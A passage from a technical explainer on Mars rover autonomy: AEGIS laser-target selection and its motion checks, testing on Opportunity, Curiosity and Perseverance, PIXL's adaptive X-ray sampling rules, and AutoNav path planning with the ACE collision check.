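The check matters more now that a target can last longer. JPL describes Perseverance's target frames as "nonvolatile", meaning they stay in memory when the rover sleeps. The rover can therefore select a rock late in the day, sleep to save energy and measure the rock after it wakes.

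A longer gap leaves more time for the rover or arm to move. A new uplink plan, written by a different shift, may also arrive during the gap. If that plan begins with arm work and the planners have overlooked the waiting target, the rover will discard the target.

AEGIS can also search a picture that the rover took earlier, which may be out of date. If the arm has moved since then, its position in AEGIS's model of the rover won't match its position in the picture. AEGIS would then exclude the wrong part of the picture and might mistake the arm's outline for a rock, much as it once selected cable fittings on Opportunity's deck. The obvious safeguard is to require that nothing relevant has moved since the rover took the picture, though JPL doesn't say whether AEGIS does this.

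According to JPL, AEGIS can also use pictures from the hazard cameras on the rover's body to find targets in the area where the arm works. Those targets are presumably the most likely to need discarding, because the arm is likely to move there next.

### Keeping the gap clear

Operators check each uplink plan for any drive or arm movement between target selection and the SuperCam measurement, so that the rover never has to discard a target.

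The mission team usually only needs to put the activities in the right order. If the rover drives, runs AEGIS, fires the laser and then moves its arm, the target is still valid when SuperCam measures it. If the arm moves before the laser fires, the rover discards the target. If AEGIS has selected five rocks and the arm moves after SuperCam has measured two of them, the mission loses the other three.

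The onboard check is still necessary because people can miss a conflict and a plan may not run as they expected. But the check can only stop the measurement, not put the activities back in the right order.

### Would it be better to check again?

The rover could instead repeat the safety checks after a movement and keep any target that passed. After an arm movement, this would not require much new software, because AEGIS already has a collision check that it could run again with the arm's new position. The flight software also repeats its own check before the laser fires, so the rover should be safe if the arm is in the way, even without the rule about movement.

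One reason to discard the target is that this rule is easier to test. The arm has either moved or not, and engineers can test both cases fairly quickly. Whether the beam is clear depends on the arm's five joints, the position of the suspension and the direction of the rock. If each joint had only ten possible positions, the arm would have 100,000 arrangements. Engineers already have to trust the collision model across that range, but using it for a second purpose would add code and more ways to fail, such as reading an old arm position by mistake.

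Removing the rule would also leave the flight software as the only protection against some arm movements. Even if the beam's path is clear, the arm may have tilted the rover and thrown off the aim.

A recheck after a drive would be much harder, because the rover would have to find the same rock in a new picture taken from a different angle and measure its distance again. It could instead use that time to run AEGIS from the beginning and choose the best rock at the new location.

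Planners can also schedule the AEGIS run for after the arm has finished moving, without new software. As long as they can usually do this, discarding targets seems better than rechecking them. The case for rechecking would be stronger if many plans needed arm work between selection and measurement.

Francis and colleagues don't report how many targets were lost to this check, so it's hard to say how many a recheck would save. Researchers could start to estimate this from the PDS Geosciences Node's *Mars 2020 Rover PLACES Bundle*, part of NASA's public archive of planetary data. Its December 2025 release covers Perseverance's locations and mechanism positions up to sol 1619, with separate files for the arm, drive system, mast and high-gain antenna. With a list of the refused targets, researchers could calculate how many the laser could still have reached safely.

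### What the check can miss

A rover can move without using its motors, by settling into loose ground after it parks or slipping on a slope. A check that detects only mechanism movements would still accept the old target.

Settling usually shifts the aim by a few millimetres at most, which matters little if AEGIS has chosen a rock large enough for a raster several centimetres wide. But a sideways slip of 5 centimetres would move the aim by about 17 milliradians, and SuperCam could miss a small rock completely.

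Neither would normally make the laser a danger to the rover, because the mast and the arm move together when the whole rover slips. If the beam was clear of the arm before the slip, it should still be clear afterwards with the same pointing. The laser may measure the wrong spot, but it won't burn a hole in a cable.

The Sun also moves while the rover and its mechanisms stay still. A target selected in the afternoon may still be pending the next morning, when the Sun is in another part of the sky. The flight software's own Sun check then has to detect any resulting hazard.

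The motion counter has a separate number for changes in the rover's estimate of its own position or attitude. That number can go up when the rover photographs the Sun or reads its motion sensors, even if it hasn't moved. According to the specification, there is no reliable way to tell such an update from a slight shift caused by the arm, but if the arm's number hasn't changed, engineers can rule out the arm.

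### When Curiosity stopped trusting its attitude

Curiosity has a much broader rule about outdated information. According to Sumner, the rover checks that a movement is safe before it starts any motor, using stored information about its joints and surroundings. If the answer is no, or "even maybe not", the motor doesn't turn.

This rule caused the stop of January 2020, which Sumner attributed to slightly wrong attitude information. But a few days later, JPL spokesman Andrew Good said in Universe Today's *A Glitch Caused Curiosity to Freeze in Place. But It's Better Now* (2020) that Curiosity's estimate of its attitude had been correct all along. The system that measures orientation had failed one error check while starting up, and the software is designed to stop relying on the estimate unless every check passes.

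Good's account is probably more accurate, since the engineers had had longer to study the data. If so, Curiosity stopped because of a false alarm, just as Perseverance may discard a target that is still safe to measure. The consequences were much more serious for Curiosity, which could not make certain movements until people on Earth had confirmed its attitude and allowed them again. Perseverance loses only an observation and continues with its plan.

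Curiosity had not moved, so the team's existing pictures still showed the ground in front of it. The next science plan could therefore include the postponed arm work on two pieces of bedrock, which Guzewich calls Moffat Hills and Trossachs.

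## AEGIS: testing on Earth and first use on Mars

Engineers have prepared AEGIS for three rovers. Each time, they needed evidence that it would choose suitable rocks and do no harm if something went wrong. They gathered this evidence from tests on ordinary computers, on duplicate rovers and on Mars.

### Opportunity: from single functions to a whole rover

Estlin and colleagues describe a test campaign that began with unit tests. Each unit test checks one function, for example by giving the ruggedness calculation a square and checking that the answer is 16. When the engineers found a bug, they wrote a unit test that failed because of it, then fixed the code until the test passed. They kept the test, so the bug could not return unnoticed. By the end they had 348 unit tests, which ran automatically every night.

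The engineers tested whether AEGIS picks good rocks, which unit tests can't show, on 246 NavCam pictures from the twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The pictures showed cobbles, dunes, craters, outcrop and bare soil. The engineers used them to tune settings that nobody could change after the upload, and the mix of terrain kept them from tuning AEGIS too closely to one kind of ground. Once they were satisfied with its performance on every picture, they fixed the settings and recorded the results. A program then compared the latest version's choices with that record each night.

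The nightly comparison could detect an accidental change in behaviour, but it couldn't measure how often AEGIS would be right about a new picture, because the engineers had tuned it on the same 246 pictures. Estlin and colleagues don't report holding any back for a separate test. In effect, the sixteen runs on Mars became that test, and AEGIS chose a false target in three of them.

Three groups also reviewed the source code: the AEGIS developers, the developers of Opportunity's flight software, and JPL programmers who knew neither system well. A commercial tool, Coverity Prevent, regularly scanned the code for errors without running it.

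The next tests used avionics simulators, which imitate the rover's computer and electronics. The same source code can behave differently when a different compiler translates it for a different processor. The simulators quickly exposed subtle problems of this kind that desktop tests would probably have missed.

The engineers then stopped changing the code and moved to a full set of rover hardware in a sandbox the size of a building. They commanded it with sequences like the ones operators used every day, and AEGIS had to work with pictures from a real NavCam. They also tried to make AEGIS fail by giving it unsuitable settings, reducing its memory, overloading it and interrupting it partway through. AEGIS passed if it did the rover no harm and either worked correctly or stopped cleanly. This standard was sensible because AEGIS only aimed a camera, so the mission would lose little more than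 a photograph if it stopped.

After a review board approved the results, the engineers uploaded AEGIS in December 2009 and tested its parts on Mars before running them all together. AEGIS found outcrop in a checkout on sol 2138, and the final checkout, on sol 2172, was the complete run near Concepción crater. The pictures from both checkouts contained plenty of rock. In the next run, on sol 2204, AEGIS chose soil in the rover's wheel tracks.

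The team already knew that AEGIS could mistake tracks for rocks, so more testing of the software would hardly have helped. A better example of a fault that testing missed is AEGIS's choice of cable fittings on sol 2325. Testing on a duplicate rover with the same fittings could have exposed the gap in the mask, but only if someone had pointed the camera at that part of the deck.

### Curiosity: more authority in steps

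Opportunity loaded AEGIS in less than 30 seconds before a run and cleared it from memory at the next shutdown. The rover shut down several times each sol. On Curiosity, by contrast, engineers built AEGIS into the flight software. According to NASA JPL, they added about 21,000 lines of code to 3.8 million. The size of the addition is a poor measure of its risk, because the new code ran on the same processor as the rest of the flight software and could aim a laser.

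The engineers therefore had to show that AEGIS would not disturb anything else. Francis and Estlin report that it ran correctly on Curiosity's Vehicle System Testbed alongside the rover's usual background activities. The testbed runs also confirmed that the checks worked to stop the laser from hitting the rover and keep the telescope pointed away from the Sun.

Opportunity's tests could not have covered those Sun checks, because the checks address a problem the Pancam didn't have. Operators make sure the whole source image lies in a Sun-safe part of the scene. But if AEGIS picks a rock at the edge of the image, the raster may extend beyond it, in a direction nobody has checked. Estlin and colleagues explain that AEGIS therefore rejects targets close to the edge, and that operators can also limit the directions in which it may choose targets.

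The testbed also gave realistic timings. Selecting a target took two to seven minutes there, compared with less than a second for a typical picture on a desktop computer. A set of 246 pictures would take about four minutes on the desktop and between 8 and 29 hours on the testbed, so it makes sense to use the desktop for large sets and save the testbed for questions that need rover hardware. NASA JPL gives 150 to 450 seconds (2.5 to 7.5 minutes) for a full run on Mars, similar to the testbed timings.

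The upload came later than planned. In 2014 Estlin and colleagues expected it late that summer, but the schedule slipped to early 2015. In November 2014 ChemCam's autofocus mechanism developed a fault, which delayed both the final checks of AEGIS and the upload. The engineers worked around the fault by changing ChemCam's software, and their analysis showed that AEGIS needed no changes. They set a new date of August 2015 but installed AEGIS in October.

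Waiting was reasonable even though the fault was outside AEGIS. ChemCam has to focus on whatever AEGIS selects, so tests with the old focusing software could not show that AEGIS and ChemCam would work together after the change.

On Mars, engineers gave AEGIS more authority in steps, from selecting targets to firing a full series of laser pulses. Poor choices in the early rounds did no damage because engineers could check them against the picture before allowing AEGIS to act on its choices.

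Francis and colleagues report that by early December 2015, ChemCam had collected data on targets that AEGIS had found in an RMI picture on sol 1184 and a NavCam picture on sol 1187. The checkouts continued until February 2016 because the engineers needed time to study each round and had to fit the work around the mission's science, including a campaign at the Bagnold Dunes in January.

Scientists and operators then trained with AEGIS before its release for routine use in May 2016. *Incorporating AEGIS autonomous science into mars science laboratory rover mission operations* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the mission adapted its procedures and exploration strategies. That preparation mattered because a checkout can show that AEGIS follows its settings, but it can't show whether scientists will choose good settings under time pressure.

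### Perseverance: fixed settings first

In 2018 Francis and Estlin expected AEGIS to be available on Perseverance from the start of its work on Mars. The rover's first test of AEGIS on Mars took place on sol 383, more than a year after landing. Francis and colleagues don't explain the delay.

The engineers relied on some of the testing they had done for Curiosity. They also ran new tests in software and on Perseverance's Vehicle System Testbed, and reviewed the first operations on Mars in detail. Tests on Mars continued until sol 442. The operations team began using a basic version with standardized commands on sol 449, and a version with adjustable settings followed on sol 698. A NASA blog post gives the two versions' nicknames, AEGIS-Lite and AEGIS-Heavy.

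Fixed settings leave much less to test. The command that engineers borrowed for AEGIS on Opportunity had 33 slots for settings. Even if each slot could hold only two values, there would be 2³³ combinations, or about 8.6 billion. Many settings don't affect one another, so engineers don't need to test every combination, but they do have to work out which settings interact. With the settings fixed, they have one combination to test, mainly under different scenes, lighting and rover positions. Each run then adds evidence about the same configuration, and operators have fewer values to get wrong.

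AEGIS-Lite apparently selected rocks only on the rover's right side, where the arm was less likely to block the laser. It also left out SuperCam's infrared measurements.

However, success with one group of settings is weak evidence that another will work. For example, allowing very small candidates led to Opportunity's false target on sol 2428. Perseverance's operators have reduced this problem by rarely changing the target profile, so most runs use settings that have already worked many times.

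Fixed settings also don't limit the range of scenes the camera may photograph on Mars. Engineers could reproduce the run that failed because of the Sun's glare by putting a duplicate rover on a slope and shining a lamp at it, but they would have had to think of that combination to test it before the failure. Light on Mars also differs from light in a test yard because dust in the air changes the contrast between rocks and soil.

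### Which run counts as the first?

| | Opportunity | Curiosity | Perseverance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on Mars | After the upload in December 2009, until sol 2172 (March 2010) | October 2015 to February 2016 | Sols 383 to 442 (March to May 2022) |
| First use after the tests | Sol 2204 (April 2010) | Sol 1343 (May 2016) | Sol 449 (May 2022) |
| Could operators adjust the target settings at first? | Yes | Yes | No, only from sol 698 (February 2023) |

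Sources disagree about Perseverance's first use of AEGIS because they count different things. NASA and NASA JPL give sol 442, when SuperCam first fired at rocks that AEGIS had chosen. Francis and colleagues count that run as the last test and give sol 449 as the operations team's first use. Both descriptions are accurate, but a test that engineers set up and watch closely is weaker evidence about everyday use.

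The calendar dates differ for another reason. Francis and colleagues list the day people planned each activity, so they give 16 May 2022 for sol 442, while NASA gives 18 May, the day the rover carried it out. NASA JPL's page seems to mix the two systems, giving 18 May for sol 442 but the planning date, 2 February 2023, for sol 698. Counting sols from the landing puts sol 698 at about 5 February. Sol numbers are therefore more reliable than dates for matching these accounts with the rover's data.

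### How much evidence carries over to the next rover?

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes how AEGIS built up heritage, the engineering term for a component's record on earlier missions. Engineers uploaded AEGIS to Opportunity when the rover had been on Mars for almost six years, and routine use on Curiosity followed. According to the paper, these two successes led to AEGIS being included in Perseverance's primary mission.

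This order was sensible because a rover late in its mission has already returned much of its science, so the team has less to lose if new software causes trouble. The risk was also limited because Opportunity's AEGIS controlled only a camera. By the time Perseverance launched, its team had good reason to think AEGIS would be useful.

Whether AEGIS would be safe on Perseverance was a separate matter, because Curiosity's results apply only where the two rovers are alike:

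| Part of the system | On Perseverance | What Curiosity's record can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock detection | Same algorithm, Rockster | That it can find rocks in varied terrain |
| Processor | Same type, at the same speed | Roughly how long the unchanged calculations take |
| Navigation cameras | New colour cameras | Little about how rocks will look in the new pictures |
| Laser instrument | SuperCam instead of ChemCam | The general order of a measurement, but not whether the new commands work |
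| Rover body and arm | Different shape | That this kind of collision check can work, but not that the new model is accurate |
| Targets that last while the rover sleeps | New feature | Nothing |

Wiens and colleagues say SuperCam's designers meant it to work much like ChemCam, with a raster of points, an autofocus routine and pictures from an RMI. SuperCam also makes more kinds of measurement, some of them more complex. Engineers could reuse the idea of placing a raster on a rock, but still had to test the commands that carry it out.

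The same caution applies to features that engineers added later. NASA JPL lists several that go beyond the original Curiosity version, including the use of older pictures and a change to the timing of the stereo calculation that saves about 120 seconds a run. If AEGIS does its calculations in a different order, engineers need to check that it still has a distance for each rock when a filter needs one.

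Heritage is easier to extend to new cameras when it comes from tests on pictures. Perseverance had been photographing Jezero crater for more than a year before the first AEGIS test, so engineers could have run Rockster on pictures from the new cameras without using any of the rover's time. Francis and colleagues don't say whether the engineers did this.

### What the published accounts leave out

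Estlin and colleagues list the kinds of failure they tested on Opportunity's hardware, but not how many tests they ran or how many AEGIS passed on the first attempt. Francis and Estlin's account of Curiosity and Francis and colleagues' account of Perseverance also omit pass rates and the number of testbed runs. JPL may well have detailed internal records, since a review board would normally want to see them.

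The missing numbers matter most for the safety checks, because the clean record on Perseverance is little evidence that the flight software would block an unsafe shot. Engineers can test this by deliberately causing faults on a testbed, a method called fault injection. For example, they could park the arm in front of a chosen rock, or feed the software a false reading from one of the arm's joints, and see whether the software still allows the laser to fire.

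Francis and Estlin write that tests "confirmed" the checks, which could mean a handful of trials or several hundred. If the software blocked all of 20 unsafe shots, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. At two to seven minutes for each AEGIS run, 300 trials would need 10 to 35 hours of computing, plus time to move the arm and set up each fault. The trials would also have to cover different arm positions and faults, because repeating one easy case 300 times would show only that the software handles that case.

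## Perseverance: an X-ray instrument that decides where to measure longer

AEGIS picks a rock by its appearance in a picture, before any instrument has measured its chemistry. Another program on Perseverance, adaptive sampling, uses chemical measurements. It runs with PIXL (Planetary Instrument for X-ray Lithochemistry), which sits on the turret at the end of the arm and maps the elements in a small patch of rock. People choose the rock and the patch, and the program chooses only which points in the patch to measure for longer.

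PIXL aims a beam of X-rays at a spot about 0.12 millimetres across, the size of a grain of sand. Atoms in the spot absorb the X-rays and emit others, whose energies depend on the element. Two detectors count the emitted X-rays, and the resulting spectrum shows which elements are present.

### Why a few points get the extra time

A common scan covers 5 by 7 millimetres in 2,337 points. PIXL measures each point for 10 seconds, and the whole scan takes about ten hours, usually overnight. Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*, explain that the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the measuring time. Measuring a point for 40 seconds instead of 10 therefore doubles the ratio, but doing this at every point would add more than 19 hours to the scan.

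The team usually allows 22.5 extra minutes instead. It could use them in several ways:

| Use of the 22.5 minutes | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Equal shares for all 2,337 points | 0.6 seconds more per point, and a signal-to-noise ratio about 3% higher |
| More points of 10 seconds each | 135 more points, so a map about 6% larger |
| 30 seconds more at selected points | Twice the signal-to-noise ratio at 45 points |

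The last option is best when the interesting minerals are rare. On sol 851, the scan of a target named Lake Haiyaha contained only three grains of chromite, a chromium-rich mineral, and they covered nine points. A 3% improvement at every point would have barely improved the measurement of those grains. Operators also couldn't have listed the nine points in advance, because they can't predict where such grains will be or place the arm accurately enough to hit them.

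### From a spectrum to a yes or no

After each 10-second measurement, the software adds the spectra from the two detectors and reduces the combined spectrum from 4,096 channels to 22 numbers. Each number is the signal strength in a band of energies around one element's peak, usually with the background subtracted. These numbers only roughly indicate composition, and calculating how much of an element the rock contains requires modelling software that runs on Earth.

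The software then tests the 22 numbers against up to 32 rules. Most rules have this form:

(w · p) ÷ (|w| |p|) > t

Here p is the list of 22 numbers and w is a list of weights, one for each band. w · p is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Dividing by the magnitudes |w| and |p| removes the overall strength of the signal and leaves its pattern. The threshold t can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. For the machine-learned rules it is 0, so the software only has to check whether the weighted sum is positive.

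The example below uses four real weights from the chromium rule, rounded, and made-up signals. It sets the other 18 bands to zero to keep the sum short.

| Element | Weight | Signal at point A | Contribution | Signal at point B | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium | +0.87 | 1 | +0.87 | 10 | +8.70 |
| Iron | −0.13 | 20 | −2.60 | 25 | −3.25 |
| Aluminium | −0.21 | 4 | −0.84 | 4 | −0.84 |
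| Silicon | −0.02 | 10 | −0.20 | 4 | −0.08 |
| **Sum** | | | **−2.77** | | **+4.53** |

PIXL moves on from point A but measures point B for another 30 seconds. The sum would still be positive if every signal at B were half as strong. The rule responds to the pattern of elements rather than the amount of chromium, so it sometimes flags points with less chromium than the scientists wanted.

### Where the weights come from

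Some of the earliest rules came from ternary diagrams, triangles that geologists use to plot the relative amounts of three components. The top corner represents 100% of one component and the bottom edge represents none of it, so a horizontal line separates points rich in that component from the rest.

Suppose scientists want to find points where component A makes up more than 60% of the total. The condition A ÷ (A + B + C) > 0.6 rearranges to 0.4A − 0.6B − 0.6C > 0. A mixture of 70% A, 20% B and 10% C gives +10 and passes, while one of 50%, 30% and 20% gives −10 and fails. For PIXL's rule, the researchers replaced A, B and C with approximations built from the 22 signals. The method works even for a mineral that PIXL has never found.

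Once they had tens of thousands of measured points, the researchers used machine learning to derive these rules again. For the chromium rule, they labelled each earlier point +1 if it contained more than 2.25% chromium oxide by mass and −1 if it didn't. A fitting program then found the weights that best separated the two groups. The researchers tried 27 thresholds and kept 2.25% because the resulting rule found many real cases with few false alarms.

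The scientists tested each candidate rule by running PIXL's flight software on Earth with spectra from Mars. With the rules that had been on the rover, this simulation flagged exactly the same points as PIXL had, so the scientists can see what a new rule would have done before they upload it. They scored the rules on the same scans they had used to fit them, which probably made the rules look better than they were, but later scans gave a fairer test.

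Besides the rules, the team sets the length of each measurement and the maximum number of long ones. The usual limit is 45 long measurements of 30 seconds each. These settings cap the scan's duration, so planners can reserve time and power beforehand. The software may make fewer long measurements than the limit allows. On sol 567, the limit was 150 and PIXL made one.

### Twelve scans on Mars

Adaptive sampling had been in use on Mars for more than 951 sols when Lawson and colleagues wrote their paper. They give detailed results for twelve scans between sols 847 and 921, which used rules fitted to data from sols 125 to 751. Across these scans, PIXL made 511 of a possible 555 long measurements, and it used the full allowance in ten of them.

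| Rule | Correct flags | Flags below the threshold | Missed points | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium oxide | 126 | 19 | 2 | 98% |
| Phosphorus oxide | 54 | 22 | 4 | 93% |
| Titanium oxide | 25 | 31 | 4 | 86% |
| Carbonates | 68 | 85 | 488 | 12% |
| Manganese oxide | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Chromium and titanium point to spinels, a family of oxide minerals, and phosphorus points to phosphates. The software found nearly all of these.

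The false positive rates were below 0.7%, mainly because almost every point in a scan is ordinary rock, so they are a poor measure of how well PIXL used its extra time. Of the 431 flags in the table, 157 (36%) were for points below the threshold, though many of those points may still have contained some of the mineral.

The carbonate rule did much worse because PIXL can't detect the X-rays that carbon gives off. Scientists have to infer carbonates from other elements, and they compare the signals from PIXL's two detectors to rule out false ones. The onboard software can't make that comparison because it has only the sum of the two signals.

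The same limitation affected a separate rule for copper, which flags a sudden change in the signal. A crystal can reflect part of the X-ray beam into one detector and create a false peak there. The researchers examined 21 copper flags and confirmed high copper at only four of the points. Comparing the two detectors on board might have prevented many of the false alarms.

The table also leaves out points that PIXL reached after its allowance had run out, and covers about 13,300 of the roughly 28,300 points in the twelve scans. On sol 865, at a target named Dragon's Egg Rock, PIXL made its last long measurement at point 1,254 of 2,581. In the simulation, a rule for zirconium, a rare find, would have flagged three later points, the first just 23 points further on. That rule never had a chance to trigger on Mars in any of the twelve scans.

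### What the extra time gained

The long measurements were most clearly useful for removing false detections. On sol 847, the short measurements suggested that the spinels contained zinc and yttrium. When the researchers added the long measurements, both elements fell below the detection limit. The long measurements did not reveal any new trace elements of interest in the spinels or phosphates.

Some estimates of the main elements changed too. In the phosphates on sol 865, the estimate for phosphorus oxide fell from 10.4% to 7.9%, a change of about five times the stated error. Better counting may not explain the whole drop, because the second estimate also gives more weight to the points that PIXL measured for longer. Comparing short and long measurements of the same points would separate the two effects.

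The extra time made no difference for carbonates, which were so common in these rocks that the short measurements already provided plenty of data. Lawson and colleagues suggest reducing or removing the carbonate rule in such places, which would leave more of the allowance for rare minerals. A separate limit for each rule might also help.

### An even map with uneven extra time

Every point gets its 10 seconds, so PIXL still produces an evenly sampled map. The long measurements, however, over-represent minerals covered by a rule and the part of the patch that PIXL scans first.

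If 45 chromium-rich points in a typical scan each get 30 extra seconds, they make up 2% of the points but 7% of the measuring time. Adding all the spectra together without correcting for this would overestimate the chromium in the rock. Using only the short measurements avoids the problem. Trace elements need more care, because an element that appears only in the long measurements may be just as common at points PIXL measured for 10 seconds.

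The software also doesn't report which rule triggered a long measurement. The researchers had to run each rule separately on Earth to find out.

Lawson and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a spacecraft on another planet had made autonomous decisions based on real-time analysis of composition. This narrow claim seems sound, because the earlier systems relied on other data. AEGIS chose rocks from pictures years earlier, and the software to improve the placement of Curiosity's X-ray spectrometer estimated the distance to the ground.

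PIXL's software decides only whether a point is worth measuring for another 30 seconds. Scientists still have to work out what the rock contains and how it formed. Abigail Allwood, who leads the PIXL team, overstates the software's role when she says in JPL's *Here's How AI Is Changing NASA's Mars Rover Science* (2024) that it "lets PIXL reach a conclusion without humans examining the data". *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* also treats PIXL as a demonstration of adaptive measurement, not of the claims that the measurements support.

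### Keeping PIXL close to the rock but not touching it

PIXL works just 25.5 millimetres from the rock. The arm brings it near the surface, and a hexapod, a set of six motorised struts, makes the fine movements.

PIXL measures its distance from the rock by projecting a pattern of laser dots onto the surface and photographing them. The position of each dot in the picture shows how far away that part of the surface is. Foote, Allwood and Wade (2018) say in *The Planetary Instrument for X-Ray Lithochemistry (PIXL) on the Mars 2020 Mission* that the distance must stay within 2 millimetres of the best focus to keep the X-ray spot smaller than 0.2 millimetres. *PIXL's Micro Context Camera performance on the surface of Mars* reports that the distance measurements made on Mars are accurate to better than 0.1 millimetres.

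The arm expands and contracts as the temperature changes, which shifts the instrument during a scan. A sideways shift of an eighth of a millimetre would put the beam on the neighbouring point. According to Allwood, Hurowitz and colleagues (2021) in *The PIXL Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, PIXL repeatedly measures its distance to the rock, so that the struts can restore the focus, and how far the beam has drifted from its planned position, so that they can correct the aim. The team runs the longest scans at night, when the rover is asleep and the arm drifts least.

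The distance measurements also help prevent collisions. JPL's *How Perseverance's PIXL Gets Close to a Rock Target* (2023) describes a test in which an engineering model of PIXL checked whether it could approach a rock safely. The rover completes the approach only if the check passes. JPL doesn't give the criteria for passing, or say what would make PIXL stop or retract during a scan. The focus correction should move PIXL back if the arm creeps towards the rock.

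PIXL often works over a shallow patch that the rover's drill has ground flat, surrounded by rougher rock. In NASA's *The Perseverance Robotic Arm Tightrope of Abrasion Proximity Science*, Vandi Verma warns that PIXL cannot detect whether its moving hexapod has hit the surrounding rock. The team has to rule out such a collision before it grinds the patch. Software on Earth checks whether the instrument will fit, allowing for errors in the arm's position. Close-up pictures from a camera on the arm help reduce those errors. If the instrument won't fit, the team tries another position.

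### A wasted half-minute or a damaged instrument

A wrong flag wastes 30 seconds. Even if all 157 flags below the threshold were worthless, they wasted less than 80 minutes over twelve scans, or about six and a half minutes per scan. It is a greater loss if PIXL reaches a rare mineral after its allowance has run out, because the rover may drive away before anyone can repeat the scan.

Adaptive sampling can change how long PIXL stays at a point, but even a bad rule can't change the instrument's path over the rock. After a long measurement, the hexapod moves PIXL to the next point in the scan, just as it would have without one.

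A wrong movement could permanently disable PIXL by pushing it into the rock, and could also damage the other tools on the turret. A bad rule is less serious because the team can replace it at a later uplink, as it did when an earlier zirconium rule kept triggering on noise.

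## Perseverance: limits on self-driving and on routes planned by a generative model

The self-driving software AutoNav chooses a path and moves the whole rover along it, unlike PIXL's software. People decide the rover's destination, which ground it must avoid and how far it may tilt or slip. In December 2025, the team had a generative AI model on Earth do part of that planning by placing the waypoints for two drives.

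### What people set and what the rover decides

In *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues describe how planners draw the route for a long drive weeks ahead, on maps made from orbital images at 30 to 60 centimetres per pixel. On the day of the drive, the rover's drivers place waypoints along the route, about 120 metres apart or closer. They mark keep-out zones around possible sand traps and around things the rover shouldn't run over, such as sample tubes and rocks that scientists want to study. If they have fresh NavCam pictures, they usually plan up to the first 30 metres themselves and switch AutoNav on after that.

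The drivers also set limits for each drive. The rover stops if its body tilts too far, its heading leaves the allowed range, its suspension bends too much or its wheels slip too much. It also stops at a set time so the rest of the day's plan can go ahead.

Some of the drivers' judgement can't be expressed as a number. Muñoz, Bellutta and R-Moreno (2023) point out in *Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars* that a path above a field of rocks is more dangerous than one below it, because the rover could slide down into the rocks.

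AutoNav decides how to get from one waypoint to the next, but only in one of the rover's driving modes. Maimone and colleagues give the distance in each up to sol 1710, in December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full avoidance | Maps the ground and steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the ground, follows the drivers' path and stops if that path is unsafe | 257 m | 0.6% |
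| Unguarded | Follows the drivers' path | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

Published figures for self-driving differ depending on which of these modes they count. In *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues report that the rover autonomously evaluated 88% of its first 13.2 kilometres, including 1.5 kilometres on which it mapped the ground but still followed the drivers' path. Full avoidance accounts for 75.6%, so people chose the exact path for roughly a quarter of the distance. Maimone and colleagues' headline figure of "over 90%" presumably counts mapping too, since their table puts full avoidance at about three-quarters.

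### One step of a drive

In full avoidance, the rover repeats the same cycle along the way:

1. **Map.** The NavCams take a stereo pair of pictures, about one pair for every metre driven. A second onboard computer helps turn them into a height map, which holds one height for each patch of ground.
2. **Rank.** The path planner, ENav (Enhanced Navigation), draws up many candidate paths and sorts them, with the most promising at the top.
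3. **Check.** ENav works down the list with a collision check called ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation). When its time runs out, it takes the best path it has checked.
4. **Move.** The rover drives at up to 4.2 centimetres a second, so a metre takes at least 24 seconds. It works on the next step while it moves.
5. **Measure slip.** A program called Visual Odometry compares pictures from before and after the movement to work out how far the rover really went. If the wheels turned far enough for a metre but the rover advanced only 40 centimetres, the slip is 60%.

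ENav stops partway down the list because ACE uses nearly all of its computing time. *MLNav* (2022) explains that if the only safe path is at the bottom, ENav has to check every path above it first, and that if the best path lies below the cut-off, the rover takes a worse one.

JPL researchers have tried to improve the order in which ENav checks possible paths. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes two ways of predicting which paths will pass, so that ENav can check those first. Both methods greatly reduced the number of checks, and the success rate stayed the same or improved. This is a sensible use of machine learning because a bad prediction would waste computing time or lead to a longer path, but ACE would still check the path before the rover took it.

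### A collision check that assumes the worst

A computer has to refine its answer many times to predict exactly how six wheels on a jointed suspension will settle on rough ground, and the rover's processor is too slow to do that for every candidate path. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) explains how ACE instead calculates how bad the result could be.

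At short intervals along a path, ACE draws a box around the ground each wheel might touch and finds the highest and lowest points in it. It then works out the most extreme positions the suspension and body could take. Each side has three wheels, and each wheel can be at its highest or lowest point, which gives eight combinations per side. If the worst case breaks a limit on tilt, suspension angle or clearance under the belly, ACE rejects the path.

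Sideways tilt makes a simple example. Its sine equals the height difference between the two joints that connect the suspension to the body, divided by the distance between them. Suppose the joints are 1.2 metres apart, the left one could end up 0 to 10 centimetres above some reference level, and the right one 20 to 50 centimetres above it. (These dimensions are made up.)

| Case | Left joint | Right joint | Difference | Tilt |
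| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 10 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm | 4.8° |
| Middle of both ranges | 5 cm | 35 cm | 30 cm | 14.5° |
| Worst | 0 cm | 50 cm | 50 cm | **24.6°** |

With a tilt limit of 24°, ACE rejects this path, although the real tilt would probably be closer to 14.5°. The worst case may not be physically possible, since it puts every wheel at its least favourable point at once.

Otsu and colleagues accept such false alarms because the rover only has to take a detour when ACE rejects a safe path, while a single collision could end the mission if ACE accepts an unsafe one.

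But too many false alarms would leave the rover stuck. The planner on earlier rovers, GESTALT, treated the rover as a single point and enlarged every rock by the rover's radius, so it rejected any path that put even a low rock between the wheels. It often found no path where rocks covered 10% of the ground, and in parts of Jezero crater they cover 15–20%. ACE considers where the wheels will go, so it accepts a path over a rock that the rover's belly will clear.

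ACE's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the height map. If the stereo pictures give a rock the wrong height, or a wheel sinks into soft ground, the rover may end up outside the calculated range unless engineers have added a margin for this. Smooth sand is a particular problem because it looks like easy ground to drive on in a height map, so NASA has people mark sand with keep-out zones.

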